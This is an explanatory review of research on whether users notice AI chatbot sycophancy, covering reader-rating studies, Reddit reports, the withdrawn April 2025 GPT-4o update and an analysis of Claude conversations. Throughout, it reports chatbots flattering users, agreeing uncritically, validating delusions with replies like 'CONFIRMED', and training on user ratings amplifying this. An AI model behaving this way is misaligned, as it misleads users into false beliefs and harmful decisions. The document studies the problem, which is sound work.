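| Uncritical Agreement | Supported the user's view; disagreed with it (reversed); questioned the user's assumptions (reversed) | 4.46 vs 2.70; 4.20 vs 3.01 | 0.34; 0.34 | −0.01; 0.02 |
| Obsequiousness | Flattered excessively; seemed eager to please; tried to get into the user's good graces | 3.82 vs 2.17; 3.64 vs 2.37 | 0.09; −0.06 | −0.26; −0.34 |
| Excitement | Was enthusiastic about the conversation; seemed excited to engage | 3.93 vs 3.51; 4.01 vs 3.61 | 0.45; 0.45 | 0.24; 0.25 |

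Each cell gives the second study's result and then the third's. On the whole scale, the flattering chatbots scored 2.32 standard deviations above the challenging ones in the second study and 1.57 in the third. If scores follow a bell curve, a guess at the kind of chatbot based on one reader's score would be right about 88 per cent of the time in the second study and about 78 per cent in the third. So this kind of sycophancy is plainly visible in the text. The result depends on the conversations, as the drop between studies shows, and the second study had only 16.

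Even so, many individual readers missed the flattery. By the same bell-curve estimate, about a fifth of those who read a flattering chatbot in the second study, and about a quarter in the third, rated its obsequiousness neutral or lower. A user who overlooks flattery may therefore only be missing what many outside readers would also miss in the same text.

The comparison also favored the readers, because the less sycophantic chatbots had instructions to challenge users. Agreement is much easier to tell from open disagreement than from a balanced reply. Users can often tell agreement from open disagreement too, as they did in the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues.

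Readers found the two kinds of chatbot somewhat harder to tell apart when the topic was personal, which is where users have most reason to want a detached opinion. In the second study, the gap in Uncritical Agreement was 1.97 points for moral conversations and 1.53 for personal ones. Readers of the personal conversations placed even the challenging chatbot near the middle of the scale. The gap was also smaller for personal conversations in the third study.

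A more basic limit is that the three statements about agreement cover whether the chatbot supported the user's view, disagreed with it or questioned her assumptions, but not whether she deserved the support. A chatbot that rightly agreed with a sensible person would score high on Uncritical Agreement. The scale is therefore evidence that readers can see agreement and flattery, but much weaker evidence that they can see when agreement is unwarranted.

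Rehani and colleagues also had three AI models rate all 838 conversations in the pool. The models' ratings separated the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones by 4.5 to 5.1 standard deviations. This doesn't mean the models detected sycophancy better than people did. Each model applied a single standard to every conversation, while each human reader used her own, and that alone would make the models' scores less scattered. The models also received examples of what the scores meant.

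### Warmth and sycophancy

Readers mostly did not mark chatbots as sycophantic simply for being friendly, which would have made their ratings of little use. Scores on the whole scale correlated with perceived empathy at 0.32 in the second study and 0.24 in the third, so differences in one accounted for no more than about a tenth of the differences in the other. Obsequiousness had almost no relation to empathy, so a chatbot could seem caring without seeming servile.

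Of the three factors, excitement was the most strongly related to empathy, and it is also the least clearly sycophantic. It barely distinguished the flattering chatbots from the challenging ones, and Rehani and colleagues suggest that, at least in theory, it is the least necessary to sycophancy.

Some of the remaining overlap may reflect a real link between warmth and sycophancy in chatbots, rather than a mistake by readers. A model told to agree with people probably also writes more sympathetically. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) found that training for a friendly tone can make models more likely to go along with false claims. For example, most models dismiss the idea that coughing can prevent a heart attack, but a warmer one might treat it as an interesting possibility.

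The trust column may be the most informative part of the table. Readers who thought a chatbot obsequious tended to trust it less, and those who thought it excited tended to trust it more. Trust was not correlated with whether they thought it agreed uncritically. These are only correlations, but they suggest that people with no stake in a conversation can notice a chatbot agreeing with everything without trusting it less. A user who reacts the same way may share a common view that agreement is harmless unless it comes with grovelling, and isn't necessarily blinded by vanity.

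### What one transcript leaves out

Even an outside reader can't detect some sycophancy from a single conversation. *ELEPHANT* (2025) tested 11 models on both sides of the same moral conflicts. In 48 per cent of cases, the models affirmed whichever side the user took, so both the person at fault and the person wronged would have heard that they were right. Either reply could look like a fair judgment on its own, so a reader would need both transcripts to see the problem.

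An outside reader, like the chatbot, depends on the user's account. If a man leaves out what he said to his sister before she walked out, neither the reader nor the chatbot knows about it. The man does know, so in that respect he is better placed than any stranger to see that the chatbot's sympathy is undeserved, provided he is willing to think about it.

Outside judgments also depend on the standard used. The experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues disagreed about the subtler behaviours, and tests that define sycophancy differently can produce conflicting rankings. Ye and colleagues point out that SycEval, which measures how models respond to factual challenges, ranked Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while *ELEPHANT*, which measures social sycophancy, ranked Gemini as the least. Since experts and tests disagree with each other, a user who disagrees with an outside reader is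 not necessarily wrong.

### Flattery by people and early computers

Psychologists were comparing targets of flattery with bystanders long before chatbots existed. They use the term ingratiation for trying to make someone like you through compliments, agreement or favours. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that targets judged an ingratiator more favourably than bystanders did.

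There are at least two plausible reasons for the difference. The target of flattery is busy with the conversation and may have less attention for the other person's motives, or she may believe what she hears more readily because she likes it. Vonk (2002) tested such explanations in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Flattery*, and the results favoured vanity over distraction. Unlike a bystander, who wonders why someone is giving a compliment, the target can easily explain it as true.

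Rehani and colleagues suggest something similar about chatbots, since people usually think that what they say makes sense. A man who has spent a month choosing a pension plan expects a competent adviser to approve of it, so he finds a chatbot's approval harder to question than a stranger does who reads the transcript without that expectation.

Seeing through flattery may not remove its effect. Chan and Sengupta (2010), in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works*, had people read promotional material in which a shop complimented their taste in clothes. When people had time to think, they lowered their opinion of the shop because it obviously wanted their business. But their immediate reaction was still more favourable, and it better predicted what they did later. In the terms used earlier, they noticed the flattery but did not completely discount it.

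Fogg and Nass (1997) found that people respond to flattery from computers too. In *Silicon Sycophants*, 41 people played a guessing game with a computer. One group received praise they believed reflected their performance, another received praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, and a third received neutral feedback. Those who knew the praise was meaningless still felt better, thought they had done better and liked the computer more than those with neutral feedback did. They responded similarly to people who believed the praise was sincere.

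This small experiment is unusually clear about awareness, because the researchers told participants in advance what they would otherwise have had to detect. It had no outside observers, so it can't show that users see less than outsiders. It measured how participants felt about themselves and the computer, not whether they accepted bad advice. Praise for playing a guessing game is also easier to dismiss as a quirk of the software than a chatbot's detailed account of why someone was right to leave her job.

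Human flattery often has witnesses. If an assistant laughs too hard at a manager's jokes, colleagues can notice, and one of them may eventually say something. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) points out that conversations with chatbots usually lack this check, and describes AI sycophancy "less as a public performance and more as a private mirror". Companies may store the exchanges, but no one else is present when they happen. Users therefore rarely benefit from whatever advantage outside readers have unless they show someone the conversation. As a substitute, some Reddit users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* pretended to be a different person and asked ChatGPT again.

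### Thinking that it happens to other people

Two well-known findings predict that people will underestimate how much flattery affects them. The bias blind spot is the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. Pronin, Lin and Ross, who named it in 2002, found that people on average rated themselves as less affected by various biases than the average American. The third-person effect, which Davison described in 1983, is the tendency to expect mass media to influence other people more than oneself.

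Applied to chatbots, the bias blind spot would mean that a user who knows about sycophancy still trusts her judgment of her own conversation. The third-person effect would mean that she expects other users to be swayed but not herself. Both are beliefs about susceptibility, which is different from failing to notice flattery. A user might see at once that her chatbot is flattering her but wrongly think that it isn't affecting her.

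Some chatbot research comes close to addressing these questions. Cheng and colleagues conclude from their experiments on personal conflicts that anyone can be susceptible, not only vulnerable or technologically naive people. If they are right, users who think sycophancy affects only gullible people underestimate their own risk. Conlon and Schwardmann found that most experts wrongly expected sycophantic advice to reinforce other people's initial leanings. This looks a bit like the third-person effect, but the experts were forecasting an experiment, not comparing other people with themselves.

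Neither result tests the two effects. To test them, researchers would need to ask users how much a conversation had changed their own view and how much it would change the average person's, then compare both answers with measured change. The comparison is essential because a user who says she is harder to influence than most people may be right, since half of all users are less susceptible than the median.

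### Making the comparison fair

A fair comparison needs users and outside readers to judge the same conversations. Automated tests can distinguish chatbots that users rate alike, but they don't provide this comparison. In the experiments by Naveed and Fain, the ordinary chatbot sided with a user's stated view on 71.7 per cent of questions about language technology, and the strongly sycophantic one on 89.5 per cent. Users' ratings of the two did not differ significantly. But the users had discussed other topics and never saw those questions, so their ratings don't show that they overlooked the sycophancy the test measured.

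Readers also need to see what the user saw. The outside specialist in the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues saw two replies to the same question side by side, which no student did. A reader who gets a whole transcript at once has a similar but smaller advantage. The conversations in Rehani and colleagues' pool averaged ten exchanges, and a reader can take in ten compliments within a few minutes, whereas the user received them one at a time while thinking about what to type next.

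The questions each group is asked can make an even bigger difference. Readers asked whether a chatbot "showed excessive flattery" learn from the question that it might have. If users are asked only an open question about their experience, the readers will look more perceptive, whoever they are. Both groups could be given the same eight statements, but Rehani and colleagues note that they have tested the scale only on people reading other people's conversations.

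Finally, the comparison needs balanced conversations as well as sycophantic ones. Otherwise readers who are merely suspicious will seem to have better eyesight, as these invented figures illustrate:

| Who is judging | Flags per 100 sycophantic conversations | Flags per 100 balanced conversations | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users, about their own conversations | 30 | 10 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
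| Outside readers of the same conversations | 60 | 31 | 0.75 | 0.12 |

In this example, the readers flag twice as many sycophantic conversations as the users and three times as many balanced ones. The users tell the two kinds apart just as well, but are less willing to accuse a chatbot that has been nice to them, which might still do harm. A study that used only sycophantic conversations would make this reluctance look like an inability to detect sycophancy.

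Researchers could also have each participant judge a stranger's conversation as well as her own. This would compare the same person as a user and as an outside reader. If she distinguishes sycophantic from balanced replies well in the stranger's conversation but poorly in her own, then being the favoured party impairs her judgement.

She could also reread her transcript a week later, when she has nothing to type and no decision to make. If she then notices what she missed, the problem was probably inattention, and pausing before acting on the advice might help. If she still finds the chatbot's praise reasonable but strangers don't, rereading it again is unlikely to change her mind.

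## The cues people use

Some users catch flattery in their own conversations, and many have explained online how they did it. Kazi Noshin and colleagues collected such explanations for *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*. Some people judge a reply by how it sounds. Others compare it with what they already know, another chatbot's reply, or what the same chatbot told them before.

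### What Reddit users describe

The explanations come from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. Because few people use the word "sycophancy", the researchers drew search terms from 21 research papers and used software to keep those closest in meaning to "sycophancy". The final 73 terms included "flattery" and "uncritical", but also "press", "letter" and "conversation". The searches found 3,600 posts from July to December 2025, with 140,416 comments. The researchers read this material, excluded irrelevant content, and grouped their notes into themes. They paraphrased every quotation to protect the people who wrote it.

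The most obvious sign was stock wording. Users mentioned replies that opened with "Perfect" or "Beautiful" and closed with "Would you like me to...", which some saw as an attempt to keep them talking.

Others tested the chatbot against something they knew. A start-up founder suggested business ideas he knew were weak, and ChatGPT supported all of them. Some users gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, which criticized something ChatGPT had praised. Some compared versions of ChatGPT, which is harder to do reliably. One user remembered the April release of GPT-4o as objective and later ones as too agreeable. If the user meant April 2025, that was the month of the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew.

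Users also noticed contradictions. One reported that ChatGPT reversed itself on dental care, medicine and cars. Another got an alarming answer after saying they felt unwell from eating a banana and asking whether bananas are an allergen, but a balanced answer to a neutral question about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas. This isn't a clean test, because the first question mentions a symptom, which a good adviser would take into account.

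Some people noticed the sycophancy only later. Noshin and Sultana (2026) analysed the same collection of posts in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* and quoted a user whom ChatGPT had encouraged to feel wronged by a colleague. The user eventually decided that the conflict was imaginary and that acting on the advice would have created a real one.

Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.96 per cent of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy and 9.46 per cent expressed serious concern. They matched words against lists, including a standard list of emotional words. This method can't detect sarcasm, so "great, another compliment" could count as positive. The figures show that both reactions were present but are too rough to show which was more common.

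People who wanted affirmation often described trauma, low self-esteem or a lack of supportive people around them. Some credited ChatGPT with helping them recognise abuse or get through a mental health crisis. One compared its manner to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers's term for accepting a client without judgement. These users noticed the chatbot's affirmation and valued it. Some may not have been describing sycophancy, since telling someone in distress that asking for help took courage may be both kind and true.

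Learning about a chatbot's sycophancy can also hurt users. One user had been sure that a project would succeed because ChatGPT kept praising it, but lost all motivation and gave the project up after learning that the chatbot was prone to flattery.

### Why the posts can't give a detection rate

Forum posts alone can't establish a detection rate, which is the share of people encountering sycophancy who notice it. People who never notice have nothing to post, and not everyone who notices writes about it. Suppose 1,000 people use a sycophantic chatbot. If 100 of them notice the sycophancy and half of those write about it, the forum gets 50 posts. It gets the same number if 500 notice and a tenth of those write about it.

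The researchers also didn't have the conversations that users were complaining about. Some of the praise may have been deserved, and some of the contradictions may have been ordinary errors. The posts therefore can't show how often users were right to suspect sycophancy, so they can't be used to measure sensitivity. Noshin and colleagues also acknowledge that Reddit users are younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than most people.

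### What students said about everyday chatbots

The students in the debugging experiment mentioned similar cues when interviewers asked about chatbots they used in everyday life. According to Bo and colleagues, 12 of the 24 described a chatbot giving inconsistent answers because it kept trying to agree with them. Three of these 12 associated an upbeat, agreeable tone with bad answers, and one said, "I'd rather have the chatbot be rude." Two other students liked a friendly tone because it encouraged them to ask questions.

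Knowing these signs doesn't seem to have helped students spot sycophancy in the experiment, though the numbers are small. The researchers had tried to keep the tone of the two chatbots similar, and none of the three students who distrusted an upbeat tone was among the seven who described the sycophancy. Four of the 12 students who had stories about contradictory answers described it, compared with three of the other 12.

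Some students had tried asking "are you sure?" and found it futile. One had changed ChatGPT's settings to put honesty before validation, but said it kept validating. Another said that wrong information is easy to identify "if you are well-versed in the field", but that they couldn't really tell in the experiment.

This is a problem for any method that relies on the user's knowledge. The start-up founder could test ChatGPT with bad business ideas because he could recognise them. His test showed that the chatbot was too agreeable in general, but could not show which of its answers were wrong on a subject he knew nothing about.

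### Changing the tone and the opinion separately

In ordinary use, chatbots often compliment users and agree with them at the same time, so it is hard to tell which makes people suspicious. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated the two. They had 224 Americans each discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots based on GPT-4o. Each chatbot began with a balanced overview and then asked for the participant's opinion. Two of them then argued for that opinion and played down the other side, while the other two kept presenting both sides. Within each pair, one chatbot was warm and full of praise, and the other was professional and avoided praise.

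Participants then rated whether the chatbot had felt artificial, seemed insincere, or pretended things to please its users. The researchers reversed these ratings to produce a score for perceived authenticity, from 1 to 7:

| Tone | Adapted to the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

The chatbot that agreed seemed less authentic than the balanced one when its tone was complimentary, but more authentic when its tone was neutral. This reversal is statistically significant (*p* = 0.033), but the standard errors, about 0.2 for each group, imply that neither difference would be significant alone. There is therefore fairly good evidence that tone changes how people react to agreement, but it is less certain that agreement in a neutral tone makes a chatbot seem more authentic.

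Participants who found a chatbot more authentic also tended to trust it more. A statistical model based on this link implies that agreement indirectly lowered trust when the chatbot was complimentary and raised it when its tone was neutral. However, compliments also made the chatbot seem more like a social companion, and agreement made participants less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, all of which were associated with greater trust. So the chatbot that flattered and agreed lost trust by seeming inauthentic, but it may not have been the least trusted overall.

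Compliments can make users suspicious of a chatbot's agreement. A user whose chatbot agrees with her can conclude either that she is right or that it is trying to please her. If its tone is neutral, she has little reason to think it is trying to please her. One participant who had the neutral, adaptive chatbot said he didn't think it agreed because of its programming, since he had been "making good points". Praise makes the desire to please a much more obvious explanation. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one friendly signal without much thought, but start to suspect a strategy when several arrive together. In the group whose chatbot both praised and agreed, 26 of roughly 56 people wrote sceptical comments, and one compared it to a "yes man". The complimentary chatbot that kept presenting both sides probably drew less suspicion because it openly raised points against the user's view.

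These impressions did not help users detect sycophancy, though. Averaged over the two tones, the adaptive chatbots scored 3.82 for authenticity and the balanced ones 3.87, almost the same. The neutral, balanced chatbot was the least sycophantic of the four, but it scored closer to the one that flattered users and agreed with them than to the one that agreed in a neutral tone.

Asking participants directly worked only a little better. They rated how far the chatbot seemed to change its opinions to match theirs, and the adaptive chatbots averaged 4.58, compared with 4.01 for the balanced ones. If the ratings follow a bell curve, guessing which kind of chatbot a participant had used from their rating would be right less than 60 per cent of the time. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* (2026), an article about the experiment, describes the shifts in opinion as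 much less noticeable without compliments. That is plausible, but these averages can't confirm it because each combines both tones.

There is also some doubt about what participants were reacting to. They rated the complimentary chatbots only 0.16 points more complimentary than the neutral ones. Sun and Wang acknowledge that the neutral chatbots were more formal, so formality may explain part of the result.

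Suspicion does not necessarily protect people either. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, friendly and machine-like replies swayed people about equally. Sun and Wang found no significant overall change in attitudes. In an exploratory analysis, 72.9 per cent of people who used the neutral, adaptive chatbot kept or strengthened their initial view, compared with 57.1 per cent of those who used the neutral, balanced one. Each group had at most about 56 people, so chance could easily explain that difference.

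### A bad plan in a cool tone

Suppose a café owner sells 200 cups of coffee a day at £3 each, with ingredients costing £1.50 a cup. She tells a chatbot that she plans to cut the price to £2.25 because she expects to sell 30 per cent more. It replies, "Reducing price is an established method of increasing volume. On your estimate, daily sales would rise from 200 to 260 cups. Update the menu, notify regular customers, and review the number of cups sold after 30 days."

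The reply contains no compliments and no false statements, but the plan would reduce her earnings. She currently makes £1.50 on each of 200 cups, or £300 a day. After the cut, she would make 75p on each of 260 cups, or £195. To make £300 again, she would have to sell 400 cups, twice as many as now. If the chatbot would have worked this out for someone who asked neutrally whether the cut would pay, its agreement with her is sycophantic.

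The advice about reviewing the plan makes things worse. After a month she will count the cups, find that sales have risen as she predicted, and conclude that the plan worked.

A warmer chatbot might have told her, "What a lovely way to thank your regulars! I'm afraid it would cost you about £105 a day, though." Someone who judges by tone would be more suspicious of this reply, even though it is the honest one.

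### Tone and praise

Users can judge a chatbot's tone without effort, and tone is some evidence of sycophancy. The ordinary chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann tested was, on average, both flattering and inclined to agree. But a chatbot that often flatters and often agrees doesn't necessarily do both in the same reply. When outside readers rated conversations for Rehani and colleagues, the correlations between uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement ranged from 0.27 to 0.62, so even the most closely related pair shared less than 40 per cent of their variation.

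Agreement can also vary while the tone stays much the same. In the three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues gave their sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots identical instructions on tone and style, and varied only how the chatbots responded to the user's views. Participants could still tell which chatbots had validated them, so people don't rely on tone alone.

Users can easily remove or ignore this cue and still get sycophantic answers. One Reddit user made ChatGPT sound like a robot by rewording an instruction in its settings, and another had learnt to skip the compliments and go straight to the content. But in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues, most of the persuasion came from one-sided facts, which the second user would still read.

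Praise is a better guide to sycophancy when the user knows how good her work is. She can submit something she knows is poor, as the start-up founder did, or submit the same piece in two separate conversations, once as her own and once as a stranger's. Either test takes a few minutes. Naveed and Fain used a method similar to the second in their automated tests, varying whether the user claimed to have written the work or to like it. The faults the chatbot lists are more useful to compare than its warmth, because a good editor may also be gentler with the author than with a third party but give both the same verdict.

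### Giving way under pressure

A chatbot that abandons a correct answer as soon as the user objects is showing sycophancy fairly directly, and this kind of test clearly separated the four versions that Naveed and Fain compared. Objecting takes only one message, but the chatbot's response is hard to interpret because an honest chatbot should also change its answer if it was wrong.

Suppose a chatbot answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and, when a user objects without giving a reason, changes 40 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. It would then change 32 right answers and 16 wrong ones, so a user who takes each change as a correction would be misled two times out of three. She can conclude from a change that the chatbot gives way easily, but not that its first answer was wrong.

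Contradictions between conversations are even harder to interpret. Chatbots can give different answers to the same question by chance, so a user needs to repeat the question in the same words before concluding that her phrasing caused the difference.

Asking "are you sure?" is an especially weak test for sycophancy when the chatbot has already agreed with the user. The café owner hopes to hear yes, and the chatbot could truthfully confirm that 260 is 30 per cent more than 200. She would learn more by starting a new conversation with the same figures and saying that her business partner wants to cut the price and she is against it. If the chatbot supports keeping the price at £3, she knows that its approval depended on whose idea it was.

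Standing firm doesn't prove that a chatbot is right, either. Noshin and Sultana quote a user who argued with ChatGPT over an error while it twisted the user's words and repeatedly sent links to a mental health crisis line. ChatGPT conceded only after the user showed it screenshots of Gemini agreeing with them. The user took this as an admission of the mistake, and may well have been right. But ChatGPT might have conceded under that much pressure even if the user had been wrong.

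### Missing alternatives

A lack of alternatives is more closely tied to the harm than tone is. In the number-rule experiment, the chatbot misled people by showing them only examples that fitted their guess, and the café owner's chatbot misleads her by leaving out the cost of ingredients. But people are bad at noticing omissions, and someone new to a subject doesn't know what a fuller answer would contain.

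The café owner can ask the chatbot for alternatives or for the downsides of her idea, as two of the students interviewed by Bo and colleagues said they always do. This takes one sentence and can improve the advice even if the user never suspects sycophancy. It is less useful as a test, because a chatbot asked for downsides will usually find some, whether the plan is good or bad. A precise question is a better test. If she asks how many cups she must sell at £2.25 to make what she makes now, the answer is 400, and she can check it herself.

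One-sided answers can have causes other than sycophancy. Noshin and Sultana describe a user who wanted to read both sides of a contested topic, but ChatGPT said that no research supported the conservative position. The user then found a large amount of peer-reviewed work, which ChatGPT dismissed as outdated even though some of its own sources were older. The user was right that something was missing, but this was hardly sycophancy, since ChatGPT went against what the user wanted.

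### Disagreement between chatbots

Asking a second chatbot takes a few minutes and may require another account. If one chatbot praises a business plan and the other finds a serious flaw, the user has a specific claim to check. The disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong, and the harsher reply isn't necessarily more honest. One Reddit user switched to Grok partly because it called an offensive joke rude, but a chatbot that criticises a joke may not criticise the user's plans.

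Agreement between chatbots is weaker evidence than it looks. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 chatbots, and all of them endorsed users' actions far more often than people did, so two chatbots may approve of the same bad decision because they share the same bias. Users also tend to frame the question the same way for both. If the café owner pastes the same message into a second chatbot, it also gets her sales forecast without her ingredient costs, which a friend who runs a café would probably ask about.

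## Evidence from chatbots in public use

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The company expected the change to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce it. Within days, users were complaining publicly about flattery, and OpenAI withdrew the update. No experiment on detection has involved nearly as many people, and nobody had prompted these users to look for sycophancy.

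### How the GPT-4o update got through

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how that happened. OpenAI tunes its models to score well on several "reward signals", and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including to memory, had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check, although each change had looked beneficial individually.

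The new version did more than pay compliments. According to OpenAI, it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's automated tests before the release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The only warning came from expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because the trial users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

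These testers knew OpenAI's written rules, which discourage sycophancy in its models. Yet like the students who repaired code with a sycophantic chatbot, some sensed that something was wrong without identifying it.

### What the public reaction shows

OpenAI finished installing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had concluded from early use and feedback that the chatbot was not working as intended, and that night it changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

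A poster in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, complained that the chatbot called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, wrote on 30 April that he had already heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the problem.

So some people notice sycophancy without prompting, at least when it is this blatant. The number who noticed is unknown, because OpenAI did not say in either of its accounts how many users complained. People can also learn what to look for from press coverage and shared screenshots, so some who complained later might not have noticed on their own.

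It may seem odd that trial users liked a chatbot that the public then complained about, but an average can hide a dissatisfied minority. Suppose 1,000 people try each version. The old one gets 700 thumbs up and 300 thumbs down. The new one gets 750 thumbs up and 250 thumbs down, and 50 of the thumbs down come from people disgusted by the flattery. The trial then shows an improvement, but the same proportion of 500 million weekly users is 25 million people, which is more than enough for a scandal. (These figures are invented, as OpenAI published none.)

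ChatGPT's regular users could also compare the new version with the one they had used days earlier, an advantage most people lack. If OpenAI had made the same change in small steps over a year, nobody would have had such a clear comparison.

But the comparison revealed only the change, and the earlier version was also sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI described that version as more balanced, but Cheng and colleagues found that GPT-4o was among the models that endorsed users' actions far more often than people did. They may not have tested the exact version that ChatGPT's users had. Still, the outcry doesn't show that users notice the ordinary level of sycophancy in a chatbot they are used to.

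When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. This was not the version from April, and people had many reasons to miss it, including its style and familiarity. But it probably did praise them more than GPT-5 did. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) describes an audit by Kirgis and colleagues in which a program played the user in conversations of 20 turns. A language model then scored how intensely the chatbot praised the user, up to a maximum of 3. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 averaged 0.78. Some of the people who asked for GPT-4o back may have known that it flattered them.

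### Sycophancy in real Claude conversations

Public complaints reveal only what users noticed, so researchers need the conversations themselves to find what users might have missed. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

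They looked for "disempowerment", which covers false beliefs, judgements that don't reflect a person's own values, and actions that go against those values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated this potential in the rest from "none" to "severe". For someone with common symptoms who decided she had a rare disease, for example, the potential for a false belief was "none" if Claude explained that many conditions share those symptoms and suggested a doctor, and "severe" if Claude confirmed her diagnosis without caveats.

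The table combines results from the paper and Anthropic's own summary. "Acted on" means the transcript contained signs that the user had adopted the belief or judgement, or taken the action.

| Type | Severe cases | Moderate cases | Users' ratings of moderate and severe cases | Users' ratings if acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion (Claude confirms a false belief) | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | Above average | Above average |
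| Value judgement distortion (Claude decides what is right) | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | Above average | Well below average |
| Action distortion (Claude makes the user's decisions) | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | Above average | Well below average |

Reality distortion is the closest of the three to sycophancy. Its most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, and outright fabrication was rare. In some severe cases, users believed that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting them. Claude treated ordinary coincidences as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users asked "am I crazy?" and took each confirmation as further evidence. In most of the moderate and severe cases the distortion grew over the conversation, and users rarely tested the belief against anything else. This looks much like the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated.

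The other two types overlap less with sycophancy. Someone who asks Claude to write every message to her boyfriend may be giving up too much control, but Claude isn't flattering her by writing them.

Moderate or severe potential for any of these patterns appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development. About 40 per cent of all conversations were about software, so the overall rates understate the risk for people who ask about their private lives.

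The rates for severe cases are also rough. Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95 per cent of the AI's ratings were within one level of people's ratings, but even a one-level error matters for rare events. The AI rated roughly 1,100 conversations as severe for reality distortion and 6,100 as moderate. If about 600 of the conversations rated severe were really moderate, a number equal to only 10 per cent of the moderate group, more than half of the severe ratings would be wrong. Sharma and colleagues say their approach gives a broad picture, not high-precision estimates.

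### Ratings at the time and afterwards

Claude's users can rate a reply with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to more than 500,000 of these rated conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025. For every type of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a higher share of thumbs up than average.

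Anthropic describes a gap between how users perceive these interactions in the moment and how they experience them afterwards, because ratings were low where users had apparently acted on Claude's judgement or advice. The study compared different conversations and did not ask anyone to rate the same one twice, so it does not show that individual users changed their minds.

The low ratings also result partly from how the researchers identified these cases. They counted telling Claude about regret as one sign that a user had acted against her values. For example, some people sent messages that Claude had drafted, then told it "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Few of these people would probably have given Claude a thumbs up, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that such regret helps explain the low ratings.

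Something similar applies to the users who adopted false beliefs. The researchers identified them by signs that included remarks like "you've opened my eyes", which usually come from satisfied people. Anyone who saw through Claude's validation and ignored it would not have shown these signs, so the researchers had in effect selected people who hadn't noticed it.

Even so, these cases are some of the best evidence that sycophancy can do serious harm in ordinary use without the user realising. About 1 in 2,100 of the December conversations (0.048 per cent) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief. Some of these users ended relationships, confronted supposed conspirators or lost money, and most still expressed belief rather than regret. The true number may be higher, since people don't always tell a chatbot what they did next. But the study doesn't show what share of users who encounter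 sycophancy miss it, because it did not count those who noticed.

### Why a thumbs-down is not a detector

Companies already have millions of user ratings, but these are an unreliable measure of whether users detect sycophancy. Users may notice sycophancy without disliking it, and they also give a thumbs-down to replies that are wrong, slow or unwelcome, which can include honest criticism.

Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 10 of every 100 sycophantic replies and 20 of every 100 frank ones. If we treat each thumbs-down as an attempt to flag sycophancy, the hit rate is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 0.2. Sensitivity is then:

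$$d' = z(0.1) - z(0.2) \approx -1.28 + 0.84 = -0.44$$

A negative value means that the ratings are worse than random flagging, because users rate sycophantic conversations higher than others. These figures are invented, but in the Claude study, users also rated potentially disempowering conversations above average. Users might still be able to identify sycophancy very well. They might have used the button to report whether they enjoyed the conversation, which most people would assume is its purpose.

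The ratings also come from the minority of users who choose to give them, and their reasons for doing so can change. In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common during 2025 and rose sharply around June. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether Claude or its users had changed, or whether Claude had made fewer obvious mistakes, which would give users less reason to rate ordinary conversations and so increase the share of troubling ones.

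User ratings might expose sycophancy, but training on them can make it worse. OpenAI believes that its thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal probably amplified the sycophancy in the April update. More careful training signals don't necessarily solve this. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which reply is better, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies from Claude. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not substantially change the rate of disempowering ones.

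### How sycophantic chatbots are in 2026

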